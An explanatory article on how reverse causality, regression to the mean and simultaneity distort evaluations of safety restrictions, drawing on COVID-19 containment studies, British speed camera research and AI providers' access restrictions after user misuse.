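# Does a safety restriction work when rising misuse triggered it? Reverse causality in epidemic containment and AI deployment audits

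## Restrictions switched on because harm is rising

A safety restriction limits what people may do or have access to in order to reduce harm. Examples include lockdowns, restaurant closures, account bans, content blocks and paywalls on AI features. Authorities and companies usually impose restrictions because harm is already rising, which makes it difficult to tell afterwards whether the restrictions did any good. Epidemiologists and economists faced this problem on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments closed and reopened much of public life in response to case counts. Companies that run AI systems, and the auditors who examine those systems, now face a version of it.

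In mid-November 2020, when Los Angeles County was averaging 2,884 new COVID-19 cases a day, it published the thresholds at which it would tighten its rules. Restaurants, breweries, wineries and bars would have to stop serving customers on the premises if the five-day average reached 4,000 cases or hospitalizations passed 1,750 a day. The average reached 4,097 on 22 November, and the county ordered the closure from the night of 25 November for at least three weeks (Los Angeles County Public Health, *Public Health to Modify Health Officer Order to Restrict Dining at Restaurants*, 2020). Two days into the closure, the average was 4,751, past the next threshold of 4,500, and the county announced a wider order (Los Angeles County Public Health, 2020). By 6 December the average was 8,295, according to that day's health order (Los Angeles County, 2020).

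An early AI case comes from January 2023, when the speech company ElevenLabs released a demo of a voice-cloning tool. Within days users had made cloned celebrity voices say racist and homophobic slurs, and the company reported "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", according to The Star's *AI voice tool ‘misused’ as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023). ElevenLabs blamed free anonymous accounts. It limited the tool to paying customers and said it was banning accounts that made harmful content, as PC Gamer reported in *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*.

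In both cases the question is the same: how much harm would have occurred without the restriction?

### Counterfactuals, confounders and reverse causality

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people, over the same weeks, without the restriction. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues, 2020), a guide to the common ways of studying such measures, points out that the counterfactual is by definition unobserved. Let Y₁ be the number of infections in Los Angeles County with its restaurants closed, and Y₀ the number with them open. The effect of the closure is Y₁ − Y₀, but only one of the two can be observed. The county's case count doubled in the two weeks after 22 November, which is consistent with a closure that did nothing and with one that prevented a tripling. Any estimate of the effect needs a substitute for Y₀, such as last month's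 numbers or those of a neighbouring county, and its accuracy depends on how close that substitute is to Y₀.

Confounders, which affect both the restriction and the later outcome, make the substitute hard to find. Last week's cases are the obvious confounder here. They triggered the county's rule for closing restaurants, and they also helped cause next week's cases, because infected people infect others. Weeks with the closure would therefore tend to have more cases than weeks without it, even if closing restaurants had no effect.

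Reverse causality is one source of endogeneity, and the two are easily confused. A measure is endogenous when it is correlated with unobserved causes of the outcome, for whatever reason. Reverse causality means that the outcome influences the measure whose effect one is trying to estimate. For example, earlier cases prompt a closure, and the closure may reduce later cases, but an analyst who compares the two series sees only that they move together. *Are Stringent Containment and Closure Policies Associated with a Lower COVID-19 Spread*, a study of many countries, distinguishes two sources of endogeneity. Governments tend to adopt strict rules when cases are growing fast, which is reverse causality, and an unobserved variable may also affect both the rules and the growth.

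Suppose a county closes its restaurants because its residents are unusually worried about the virus and have pressed for the closure. The date was set long before, regardless of case counts, so there is no reverse causality. But the closure is still endogenous, because the same worry keeps residents home in the evenings. A researcher who compared this county with a less worried one would attribute the effect of the worry to the closure. Accounting for any influence of case counts on the closure would not remove this bias.

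### From past cases to later cases

*Causal Impact of Masks, Policies, Behavior on Early Covid-19 Pandemic* (Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf, 2020) diagrams the chain of causes for American states. In a slightly simplified version, officials and residents start each period with information about past cases. Officials use it to set containment measures, which are restrictions that a public authority imposes to slow an epidemic. Residents react to the same information, and many stay at home before anyone orders them to (voluntary caution). The measures and the caution both change mobility, meaning how much people move and meet, which researchers usually gauge from phone location data. Mobility changes transmission, and transmission changes the number of later cases. Officials and residents then act on information about those cases in the next period, so the chain forms a loop.

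Mobility is a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect. A stay-at-home order works by reducing mobility, but Chernozhukov and colleagues treat a mask mandate as acting on transmission directly, since people can wear masks without going out any less. They also allow for the possibility that an order works partly by informing people. A resident who hears that the county has closed its restaurants may conclude that the danger is greater than it seemed, and may then avoid shops that the order didn't cover. This somewhat blurs the line between official measures and private caution, but the diagram can include this effect, along with fixed differences between states, such as population, that affect every step.

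Harris (2022) argues in *Mobility was a significant determinant of reported COVID-19 incidence* that official measures, although deliberate and dated, can be subject to the same feedback as private behaviour. A mask mandate, in Harris's view, may be a response to news of rising cases just as much as one person's decision to stay off the subway.

New cases are the infections that a health department reports for a given day or week, and the growth rate is the proportional change in new cases from one period to the next. Los Angeles County's average rose by about 42 percent in the five days or so before 22 November, 16 percent in the five days after that, and 75 percent in the following nine, or roughly 7, 3 and 6 percent per day. Analysts often prefer growth rates to raw counts because the same amount of mixing produces more new infections when more people are infectious.

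The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when it is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. *L.A. City and County COVID-19 Weekly Update (November 16, 2020)* (2020), a digest by the law firm Manatt, put the county's figure at 1.03, which means 100 infected people would infect 103 others. Cases then climbed much faster than 1.03 implies. Transmission may have jumped that week, or the figure may have been out of date, since health departments estimate it from reports of earlier infections.

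Haber and colleagues trace the delay between a mask order and its effect on reported infections, and the steps for a restaurant closure are much the same. Once the order takes effect, people change their habits, though some will have done so in anticipation. If the order works, fewer infections follow, but people already infected still have to develop symptoms, find a test, and wait for a laboratory to process it and the health department to publish the result. Haber and colleagues put the typical lag at many weeks for most COVID-19 outcomes. A closure less than two days old therefore cannot explain the slower growth that Los Angeles County saw up to 27 November.

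Health departments also record only a share of true infections, called the detection rate. Harris gives an example from the Omicron wave of early 2022, when large American counties reported about 9 cases per 100 residents. If the authorities recorded only one infection in four, about 36 in every 100 residents had caught the virus. Officials who set a threshold at 4,000 cases are therefore acting on a late and partial count, and a researcher who later judges the closure by reported cases relies on the same count.

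### The same loop at an AI provider

In the AI case, a provider is the company that runs a model and controls who can use it. A company that has published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can do little to restrict people who already have a copy. Access tightening is any step a provider takes to reduce what users can do. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts such steps into restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its features or capabilities, bans on certain uses, and complete shutdown.

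The loop begins with misuse. The provider learns of some of it through reports, which may be complaints from victims, news stories or alerts from its own software, and responds with a restriction. Some users then give up, some pay for the feature, and others look for a way around the restriction. Their behaviour determines later misuse, some of which leads to new reports. User behaviour plays the same role here as mobility does in the epidemic.

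O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, and journalists discover that people are using agents built on its model to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for all but a few pre-approved customers. Over the next several months, it identifies the culprits and adds further restrictions and tracking, then lifts the hourly limit. If misuse has fallen by then, the limit, the other restrictions and the bad publicity may each have contributed.

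According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations that may involve violence or other violations, trained reviewers assess them in context, and the company revokes the user's access if it finds an offence that merits a ban. OpenAI says it also strengthens its models, detection methods and review processes, partly "in response to observed usage". So rising misuse can lead the provider to tighten access and search harder for misuse at the same time. A government may likewise expand testing as it imposes a lockdown in an epidemic, but at an AI provider a single company controls both the restriction and the count of misuse.

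OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the American reporting system for child sexual exploitation, for the first half of 2026. This number covers only what OpenAI detected and passed on, so the amount of misuse behind it is unknown. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 and is tightening access again. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end conversations that show a fixation on violence. The referrals also depend on what OpenAI detects, so if they rise next year, the reason could be an increase in dangerous users or better detection.

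The two loops differ in whom caution protects. A person who stays at home during an epidemic protects himself as well as others. The victims of AI misuse are often third parties, such as the celebrities whose voices ElevenLabs' users cloned, and they cannot make themselves safer by using the tool less. Users may become more careful when misuse makes the news, but presumably because they fear a ban or public disgrace, and publicity can also show newcomers what the tool can do. There is no good reason to assume that users' reactions to such news reduce harm as much as voluntary caution does in an epidemic, or even that they reduce harm rather than increase it.

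A deployment audit is an internal or external examination of how an AI system and its safeguards perform in actual use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes external audits in which independent experts use confidential information to verify leading developers' claims about safety and security. These audits would cover intentional misuse, among other risks. The paper recommends continuous automated monitoring, periodic deep assessments, and reviews triggered by particular events, such as serious incidents. Reviews triggered by serious incidents start for the same reason as many of the restrictions they examine, so an auditor who relied on them alone would mostly see restrictions that began when harm was unusually high.

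### Three questions about effect

A restriction can work in at least three senses. It can block the targeted act, lower harm on the service, or lower harm overall. The Los Angeles closure targeted eating and drinking on the premises, and a few inspectors could have checked whether that had stopped. If the rooms were empty, fewer people almost certainly caught the virus in restaurants and bars. Whether fewer people in the county caught it is much less certain, because friends who cannot meet in a restaurant may meet in someone's kitchen. Infections also cross borders, as Haber and colleagues note, so even a count for the whole county is incomplete.

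With an AI service, a restriction can more easily block the use it targets without reducing harm. ElevenLabs could stop anonymous visitors from cloning voices for free by removing the free version. It conceded at the time that a paywall "won't always prevent abuse", since a paying customer can clone a voice for the same purpose, although payment makes the customer less anonymous. The restriction could therefore block its target completely while the number of abusive clips made with the tool stayed about the same. A restriction may also cover only some of a company's products. When xAI limited image generation by its chatbot Grok on the social network X to paying subscribers in January 2026, the separate Grok app still made images for free, as Bloomberg reported in *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

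Overall harm includes harm that moves elsewhere, which researchers call displacement. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new limits on describing past attacks apply even to details that are available elsewhere online. Even if ChatGPT always withholds those details, a determined person may still find them with a search engine. The limits could still help if searching takes effort, or if a conversation with a chatbot encourages violence in a way that a web page does not. A provider can learn much about the first two questions from its own records, but it needs outside information to answer the third. ElevenLabs' logs, for example, don't record abusive clips made with a rival's tool.

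## Why a before-and-after comparison can mislead in either direction

The recent past is the obvious substitute for the missing counterfactual. An analyst compares average harm in the weeks before and after the restriction, and attributes the difference to the restriction. Haber and colleagues call this a pre/post study and point out that it assumes harm would have stayed constant without the restriction. This assumption is poor for most epidemics because infection rates rarely stay constant.

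A before-and-after comparison is more misleading when the restriction's trigger, the observation or rule that causes someone to switch it on, depends on harm. Such a trigger tends to fire when harm is growing and may keep growing for a while (momentum), or when harm is high by chance and likely to fall anyway (regression to the mean). If officials keep adjusting the restriction as harm changes, the two also keep influencing each other (simultaneity). These distortions can make a useful restriction look harmful or a useless one look successful.

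### Momentum

Suppose reports of misuse at an AI provider grow by 50 percent a week, from 100 to 150 to 225. The provider has decided to restrict access once weekly reports pass 200, so it acts at the end of the third week. The restriction slows growth to 20 percent a week.

| Weekly reports | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the restriction | 270 | 324 | 389 | 328 |
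| Without it | 338 | 506 | 759 | 534 |

The restriction prevented 39 percent of the reports that would otherwise have arrived in the three weeks after it began. Reports averaged 328 in those weeks and would have averaged 534 without it. A before-and-after comparison makes the restriction look useless or harmful because reports doubled from their average of 158 in the three weeks before.

The size of the benefit also depends on when the analyst stops counting. The restriction prevented 20 percent of reports in week 4 and 49 percent in week 6, although growth was 20 percent instead of 50 percent in both weeks. An analyst who compared growth rates would have seen that drop immediately.

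A restriction that arrives late can also look more effective than it is, because misuse was already falling. Suppose reports have peaked and are dropping by 20 percent a week, from 300 to 240 to 192, when a provider introduces a measure that does nothing. If the decline continues at the same rate, reports will average 125 a week over the next three weeks, against 244 over the previous three, and the measure will appear to have halved misuse.

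### Regression to the mean

Now suppose there is no trend. The number of weekly reports varies by chance, following a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two weeks in three fall between 80 and 120. Each week's number is independent of the others. The provider restricts access after any week with more than 130 reports, and the restriction has no effect.

A count above 130 is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and chance alone produces one about every 15 weeks. The average of such weeks is

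100 + 20 × φ(1.5) / (1 − Φ(1.5)) ≈ 139,

where φ(1.5) is the height of the standard bell curve at 1.5 and Φ(1.5) is the share of the curve below that point. The following week is an ordinary one, with 100 reports on average. Reports therefore seem to fall by 28 percent. This is regression to the mean: an unusually high measurement owes part of its height to luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next measurement.

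A stricter trigger makes a useless restriction look more effective. If the provider waited for a week above 140, the triggering week would average about 147 and the restriction would appear to cut reports by 32 percent. The apparent effect is smaller at first if high counts tend to persist from one week to the next. If half of any departure from 100 carried over into the next week, reports would drop only from 139 to 119 in the first week, or 14 percent, and then drift towards 100.

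### Speed cameras at crash sites

Road safety researchers have measured this effect in detail, because British authorities chose many speed camera sites based on recent crashes. *Costing lives or saving lives* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004) reports that the guidelines for new sites required at least eight injury accidents per kilometre in the previous three years, four of them fatal or serious. Allsop (2010) observes in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* that evaluators' "before" period often overlapped with the years whose crashes had qualified the site for a camera.

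To check how much luck had affected the comparison, Allsop used figures from several of the local partnerships that ran the cameras, covering the three years before the "before" period. Their sites had 757 fatal or serious collisions or casualties in those earlier years and 910 in the "before" period, although the national trend implied a fall to about 681. Roughly a quarter of the 910 was therefore a temporary excess that would probably have disappeared without cameras. The partnerships were not a representative sample, as Allsop says, but the excess is hard to explain without regression to the mean.

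The standard correction is the empirical Bayes method, which replaces a site's recorded crashes with an estimate of its long-run rate. Maher (2013), in *Statistical Advice*, sets out the steps for Scotland's camera programme. The analyst first builds a model from other roads that predicts how many accidents a site should have, given its traffic, length and junctions. The adjusted "before" figure m is then a weighted average of this prediction, μ, and the number actually recorded, X:

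m = αμ + (1 − α)X, with α = 1 / (1 + μ/K).

K is larger when the model is more precise, and a larger K shifts weight from the site's own record to the prediction. The prediction also gets more weight when μ is small, because a few accidents are weak evidence of a site's underlying danger.

In Maher's worked example, a rural site had 8 injury accidents in three years, the model predicted 6.12, and K was 1.92. The prediction gets a weight of 0.24, so m = 0.24 × 6.12 + 0.76 × 8 = 7.55. The "after" period lasted eight years, during which accidents were falling nationally. To adjust for the longer period and the national decline, Maher multiplies 7.55 by 2.19 and expects 16.5 accidents without a camera. The site had 10, a reduction of 39.5 percent. If Maher had used the recorded 8 instead of 7.55, the reduction would have been 43 percent.

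The correction at that site is small, but it can be much larger for rarer events. Mountain and colleagues studied 62 fixed cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit. Fatal and serious accidents within 500 metres fell by 34 percent. The researchers attributed 18 percentage points of the fall to regression to the mean, 5 to the national trend and 11 to the cameras, though the estimate for the cameras was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Injury accidents of all kinds fell by 26 percent at the same sites, and nearly all of that fall remained after correction. There were 1,305 injury accidents but only 211 fatal or serious ones, and chance has a larger effect on small counts. By the same reasoning, a provider that restricts access after a few serious incidents should expect more regression to the mean than one that acts on thousands of minor reports.

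Maher and Mountain also corrected part of the government's four-year evaluation of its camera programme. Fatal and serious collisions at the sites they examined had fallen by 54 percent. They attributed 34 percentage points of that fall to regression to the mean, 10 to trend and 10 to the cameras. Maher elsewhere puts the camera effect at 19 percent, against 50 percent without the correction for regression. The 19 percent is consistent with the 10 points, apart from rounding, because it is a share of the collisions that would have happened without the cameras. Of every 100 collisions in the "before" period, 44 would have disappeared anyway, and the cameras prevented 10 of the remaining 56, or about 18 percent.

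The method depends heavily on the choice of comparison roads. Engineers and police officers had picked camera sites partly for a history of speed-related collisions, whereas the model's predictions came from all classified roads with the same speed limits in six counties. If camera sites were more dangerous than those roads in the long run, some of their extra collisions were not due to chance, and the correction for regression to the mean removed too much. Allsop therefore thinks that Mountain and Maher probably underestimated what the cameras achieved. Separately, Fawcett and Thorpe argue in *Mobile safety cameras* that the empirical Bayes method understates the uncertainty of its estimates compared with a fuller Bayesian analysis.

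Careful study design can avoid this problem. If some time passes between the decision to treat a site and the treatment, the analyst can use that interval as the "before" period, because accidents in that interval did not influence the decision. Maher cites a study of 906 sites that received safety measures, where the interval was at least six months. Accidents fell by 43 percent compared with the period that had prompted the decision, but by only 23 percent compared with the interval. The analyst can also measure a whole road network, including the sites that never qualified for a camera, so that improvements at unlucky sites tend to be offset, on average, by increases in accidents at lucky ones. Allsop describes an evaluation of this kind in West London, which estimated that speed cameras produced a net reduction in fatal and serious collisions equal to about 6.4 percent on the main roads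 that had them.

Speed cameras very probably prevent crashes, but uncorrected figures often overstate how many. In York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025), statisticians from Newcastle University estimate that mobile cameras reduced casualties by 36 percent across a sample of 50 sites, after correcting for trend and regression to the mean. In their earlier results, the correction reduced the apparent benefit from 28 percent to 20 percent at 22 sites in North Yorkshire, and from 32 percent to 7 percent at 56 sites in the Northumbria police area. Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver ‘significant reduction in road traffic accidents’* (2017) covers an Imperial College London study that compared 771 camera sites with 4,787 other points on the network and found 30 percent fewer collisions.

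The same bias can also make cameras at particular sites look harmful. Mountain and colleagues describe press reports that listed the "worst" cameras, where serious accidents had gone up after installation. Some of those sites may, by chance, have had unusually few serious accidents beforehand.

### Simultaneity

Momentum and regression to the mean can both arise from a single decision to restrict. Simultaneity arises when restriction and harm keep affecting each other. Let Y be the amount of harm in a given week and R the strictness of the restriction, both measured as departures from their usual levels. Then

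Y = bR + u

R = cY + v.

Here b is the effect of the restriction on harm, which is negative if the restriction works, and c is the response of officials or the provider to harm. The term u covers everything else that affects harm, such as a new trick for misusing the model, and v covers every other reason for tightening or loosening the restriction, such as a change of management. We assume that u and v are uncorrelated.

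The usual way to estimate b is to plot harm against strictness and fit a line by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible. As data accumulate, the slope of this line approaches Cov(R, Y) / Var(R), the covariance of restriction and harm divided by the variance of the restriction. To see what that amounts to, substitute each equation into the other and solve:

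Y = (u + bv) / (1 − bc)

R = (cu + v) / (1 − bc).

Both expressions contain u, so anything that increases harm also increases the restriction. The covariance and variance are

Cov(R, Y) = (c·Var(u) + b·Var(v)) / (1 − bc)²

Var(R) = (c²·Var(u) + Var(v)) / (1 − bc)².

Dividing the first by the second, and separating out b, gives the limit of the estimate:

b + c·Var(u)(1 − bc) / (c²·Var(u) + Var(v)).

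The second term is the bias. If b = −0.5, so that each unit of restriction removes half a unit of harm, and c and both variances equal 1, then the bias is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the estimate converges to −0.5 + 0.75 = +0.25. The restriction appears to increase harm even though it reduces it, and more data would make the analyst more confident of the wrong sign.

The limit is also a weighted average of b and 1/c. The slope would be 1/c if officials followed their rule exactly, because every point would then lie on the line R = cY. In the example, b and 1/c get equal weight, so the limit is 0.25, halfway between −0.5 and 1. The weight on b grows with Var(v), the variation in the restriction that isn't a response to harm. If Var(v) were 2, the limit would be zero. If it were 4, the limit would be −0.2, which has the right sign but is less than half the true size.

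When officials respond to rising harm by loosening restrictions, the comparison can instead overstate how well a restriction works. For example, a provider's reviewers might ban fewer accounts in busy weeks because they cannot keep up, so that c = −0.5. If the true effect is b = −0.5, then with unit variances the estimate is −0.8.

### The thermostat

A restriction can have a strong effect and still show almost no correlation with harm. Economists usually call this case Milton Friedman's thermostat. The American Prospect quotes a version from the blog *Worthwhile Canadian Initiative*, in which a passenger watches a driver try to keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The passenger doesn't know that pressing the accelerator speeds up a car or that hills slow it down. If the driver is good, the pedal moves up and down while the speed hardly changes, so the passenger could easily conclude that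 the pedal has no effect on speed.

*The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003) compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a fairly good one. The central bank had learned to offset changes in velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. It held money growth to 3.2 percent a year while velocity rose between 1988 and 1997, and let money growth reach 7.5 percent when velocity fell. Inflation stayed relatively low and stable throughout. Friedman did not draw the statistical lesson, but it follows from his example. Someone who looked only at money and prices would see money growth more than double with little effect on inflation, and might conclude that money doesn't matter.

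Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, measured the effect in a simulation. A controller adjusts its output to keep a quantity at zero, where the quantity is the sum of that output and a random disturbance. The controller keeps changing its output as long as the quantity is not zero. Its output therefore reflects accumulated past errors, whereas the restriction in the equations above responds only to the current week.

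The controller worked well, since the disturbance varied about 23 times as much as the error that remained. Yet the correlation between the controller's output and the quantity it controlled was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero, even though the output directly affects that quantity. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, even though the controller never observed the disturbance directly. Kennaway argues that this defeats any method that infers causes from correlations by assuming that causally linked variables are always correlated, and a longer record would not help.

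If an AI provider tightened and loosened access so skilfully that misuse stayed at 100 reports a week, its records would show the restriction changing while misuse stayed constant, even though the restriction was working. To detect the effect, an auditor would need to measure the pressure towards misuse that the restriction was offsetting, or get the provider to vary the restriction for reasons unrelated to misuse.

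Such precise control is unlikely in practice. Kennaway's controller remains stable under a delay only if it responds slowly enough, with a strength below about one divided by the delay. Health officials working from case counts several weeks old face a similar limit and must respond gently or risk overshooting. Their restrictions are more likely to produce a muddled correlation than a zero correlation, and the muddled one is no easier to interpret.

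### What an interrupted time series can repair

An interrupted time series is a before-and-after comparison that models the earlier trend. The analyst fits a curve to several observations from before the restriction, extends it past the start date, and treats the gap between the curve and the later observations as the effect. This assumes that harm would have followed the curve without the restriction, but the curve need not be flat.

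Projecting the earlier trend forward can remove the distortion from momentum if the model assumes the right kind of growth. In the first example, reports rose from 100 to 150 to 225. An analyst who assumes constant percentage growth projects an average of 534 for the next three weeks and recovers the true reduction of 39 percent. An analyst who fits a straight line projects an average of only 346 and finds a reduction of 5 percent. Haber and colleagues warn against straight lines because epidemics seldom follow them. A logarithmic scale sometimes helps because it turns constant percentage growth into a straight line.

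Modelling the trend can, however, increase the error caused by regression to the mean. Suppose the provider with no trend had two ordinary weeks of 100 reports before the triggering week of 139. The three-week average falls from 113 before the restriction to 100 after it, or about 12 percent. A straight line fitted to the first three weeks slopes upwards and projects an average of 172 for the next three. Against that projection, a restriction that had no effect seems to have prevented 42 percent of reports. A longer record reduces the error. With 19 ordinary weeks before the triggering one, the apparent benefit is about 8 percent.

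The method also does not deal with simultaneity. It treats the restriction as a single interruption, but a provider that tightens and loosens access every week in response to reports leaves no clean period before or after. Even a single restriction can mislead the analyst if someone imposed it because they expected harm to change, which Haber and colleagues identify as another form of reverse causality. Suppose misuse has been steady at 100 reports a week, and a provider expects it to double before an election. It restricts access in advance and holds reports to 140. The analyst sees a 40 percent increase, when the restriction prevented 30 percent of the expected reports. Adjusting for past cases would not help either, because the provider's forecast relied on information that was not in the past counts.

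Haber and colleagues list further conditions that COVID-19 studies often failed to meet. The analyst must choose the delay between a measure and its effect in advance, because picking whichever delay gives the most striking result is a form of data-dredging. Authorities must not change how they count harm at the same time as the measure takes effect. Before-and-after tests on AI incident data may also fail this condition. Nothing else that affects the outcome may change during the study. If a government closes bars and requires masks in the same week, an interrupted time series can at best estimate their combined effect.

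Voluntary caution is harder to rule out than a second government order. If caution alone had slowed growth from 50 to 20 percent in the week the restriction began, the weekly counts in the first example would be the same. An analyst who projected the earlier growth would still credit the restriction with preventing 39 percent of the harm.

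## Separating official containment from voluntary caution

Many Americans began staying at home in March 2020 before anyone ordered them to. Subway ridership in New York City nearly collapsed in the second week of that month, and the curve of new cases flattened one to two weeks later. Harris points out that no authority had told New Yorkers to stop taking the subway en masse. When officials issue an order during such a decline, mobility will keep falling even if the order changes nobody's plans.

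### Mobility as mediator and response

Stay-at-home orders and fear both reduce mobility, and phone data show only their combined effect. Suppose trips in a city fall from 100 a day to 70 in the two weeks before an order, and to 40 in the two weeks after it. If fear alone would have cut trips to 50, the order accounts for 10 of the 30 trips lost after it began. An analyst who attributes all 30 to the order overstates its effect on mobility threefold, and will also overestimate the infections it prevented by keeping people at home.

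To separate an order's effect from voluntary caution, an analyst has to estimate how much of the fall in mobility the order caused, and then how much that part of the fall reduced infections. Comparing places with and without an order that had similar mobility is meant to remove the effect of voluntary caution, but it also removes the order's own effect, because the order works by reducing mobility. A stay-at-home order that prevented thousands of infections purely by keeping people indoors would appear useless in such a comparison.

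### Why an order is a poor instrument for mobility

When the outcome affects a variable such as mobility, economists often look for an instrument, which shifts the variable and affects the outcome only through it. Official orders seem a natural candidate. To estimate the effect of mobility on growth, the analyst divides the difference in growth between places with and without an order by the difference in their mobility.

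Harris considers this approach and rejects it, because officials respond to rising cases just as residents do. For example, suppose that each point of mobility adds one point to the weekly growth rate of cases, and that an order lowers mobility by 20 points. If officials issued orders at random, growth would be 20 points lower under an order, and the ratio would be 20/20 = 1, the correct value. If they instead issued orders where growth would have been 10 points higher anyway, growth would be only 10 points lower under an order, and the ratio would be 10/20 = 0.5.

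An order can also fail as an instrument if it reduces infections in some way other than by reducing mobility. Suppose officials do issue orders at random, but people frightened by an order start wearing masks, which takes another 10 points off growth. The ratio is then 30/20 = 1.5. The two errors could offset each other, but the analyst could not tell whether they did.

Hoshi, Kasahara and colleagues (2021), in *Trade-off between job losses and the spread of COVID-19 in Japan*, used an index of containment policy as an instrument for mobility to estimate job losses across Japan's prefectures. Their results were similar to those of their ordinary regression. For job losses, the instrument is valid only if the index is unrelated to any cause of them other than mobility. That is also doubtful, because employers who read about rising cases may lay off staff in anticipation of a bad season just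 as officials tighten the rules. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore only mildly reassuring.

Harris instead used differences in how strongly people reacted to the same news, the emergence of the Omicron variant in late November 2021. Among 111 American counties with more than 600,000 residents, cases peaked earlier and lower where mobility fell more between 20 December and 3 January. Each additional 1 percent decline in mobility was associated with 0.63 percent fewer reported cases in the peak week (95 percent confidence interval 0.40 to 0.86).

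But mobility may have fallen further in some counties because Omicron was already spreading faster there. Counties with larger declines did have somewhat more cases in the week ending 3 January. Harris therefore controlled for the early acceleration of cases when regressing the later change in cases on the change in mobility. If early acceleration had driven both changes, the coefficient on mobility should have dropped to zero, but it hardly changed. Harris concludes that any bias from reverse causality is probably small.

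This test detects only reactions to recorded cases. Harris also argues that people were responding to news of a coming surge, citing a fall in mobility two to three weeks before cases peaked. If people in some counties expected a worse wave for reasons not yet reflected in the early counts, the test would miss their reaction. Some researchers have instead looked for changes in mobility caused by neither official orders nor residents' fear, such as those due to rainfall.

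### A model of orders, information and behaviour

Chernozhukov and colleagues keep orders and caution apart by including the information that prompts both. Their model has an equation for each step of the chain from past cases to later ones. Officials set policies P in response to information I, which includes the recent number of cases and its growth:

P = ηI + δ₁W + e₁.

W stands for confounders such as a state's population, its poverty rate and the month, and e₁ for every other reason that a state adopts a policy. Residents then decide how much to move about, given the policies and the same information:

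B = βP + γI + δ₂W + e₂.

B is behaviour, measured by Google's phone data on visits to workplaces, shops, grocery stores and transit stations. The coefficient β is the effect of policy on behaviour, and γ is the voluntary response to information. Growth in cases two weeks later depends on all three:

Y = αB + πP + μI + δ₃W + e₃.

Y is the logarithm of the ratio of one week's new cases to the previous week's. The two-week delay allows for the time between infection and a confirmed case, so Y cannot influence the behaviour that precedes it. W also includes growth in testing here, because more tests find more cases. Policy has its own coefficient, π, for direct effects such as those of a mask mandate. Information also has its own coefficient, because people who hear of rising cases may wash their hands more or keep their distance in ways that phone data don't show.

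Substituting the equation for behaviour into the one for growth gives

Y = (αβ + π)P + (αγ + μ)I + other terms.

A policy has a direct effect, π, and an indirect effect through behaviour, αβ, so its total effect is αβ + π. The total effect of information is αγ + μ. If we leave W aside, regressing behaviour on policy without controlling for information gives β + γ·Cov(P, I)/Var(P) instead of β. Bad news reduces mobility, so γ is negative, and it also prompts orders, so the covariance is positive. The second term is therefore negative, which makes orders seem to reduce mobility more than they do.

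All this assumes that the leftover terms e₁, e₂ and e₃ are uncorrelated with one another. Once the analyst accounts for I and W, a state's remaining reasons for issuing an order must be unrelated to its residents' remaining reasons for staying at home. A state where unusually worried residents press for an early closure violates this condition unless I or W captures their worry.

The researchers can check part of the model by estimating the total effect in two ways. They combine the separate coefficients by multiplying and adding them, and they also regress growth directly on policy and information, leaving out behaviour. The two estimates should roughly agree, but Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that agreement does not prove the model right and that only a controlled experiment could validate it.

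### What changes when people follow the national news

The data cover the American states and the District of Columbia from 7 March to 3 June 2020. Business closures illustrate how the indirect effect is calculated. According to the estimates, they reduced visits to workplaces by 0.081 (8.1 percent of the January and early February level), to shops by 0.136, to grocery stores by 0.088 and to transit stations by 0.080. The coefficients of case growth on those four kinds of visit are 1.055, 0.594, −0.471 and 0.347. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives

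−0.085 − 0.081 + 0.041 − 0.028 = −0.153.

The negative coefficient on grocery visits would mean that more shopping for food slows an epidemic, which is hard to believe. The four kinds of visit rose and fell nearly together, so the regression cannot reliably separate their effects. Their combined effect is more trustworthy than any one coefficient.

The table shows the effects on case growth. The first three columns of numbers use only each state's own case counts as information, and the last adds national counts.

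| Policy | Direct | Through behaviour | Total | Total with national counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks for employees | −0.09 | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| School closures | −0.07 | −0.37 | −0.45 | +0.02 |
| Stay-at-home orders | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Business closures | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| All together | −0.18 | −0.52 | −0.69 | −0.20 |

Because Y is a logarithm, −0.69 means that the policies together halved the ratio of each week's new cases to the previous week's. When the model includes national counts, the estimated reduction is only about 18 percent, and it is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Transit use in the median state was about 50 percent below normal at its lowest point in early April. Including national counts also lowers the share of that fall attributed to the policies, from roughly 75 percent to 35 percent.

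School closures account for most of the change in the estimates. About 80 percent of states closed their schools within a day or two of 15 March, and all had done so by early April. Fear of the virus was also rising across the country then. Because so few states kept schools open for long, the regression has almost no comparison group, and whether it attributes the fall in mobility to closures or to news depends on which variables the analyst includes. States adopted mask mandates for employees at more varied times, and the estimated effect of those mandates is more stable.

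People follow national news, which is a reason to include national counts. But Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that these counts may also pick up anything else that changed across the country at the same time, including policies missing from their data. The version with national counts could therefore attribute the effects of official measures to voluntary caution, while the version without them could do the opposite.

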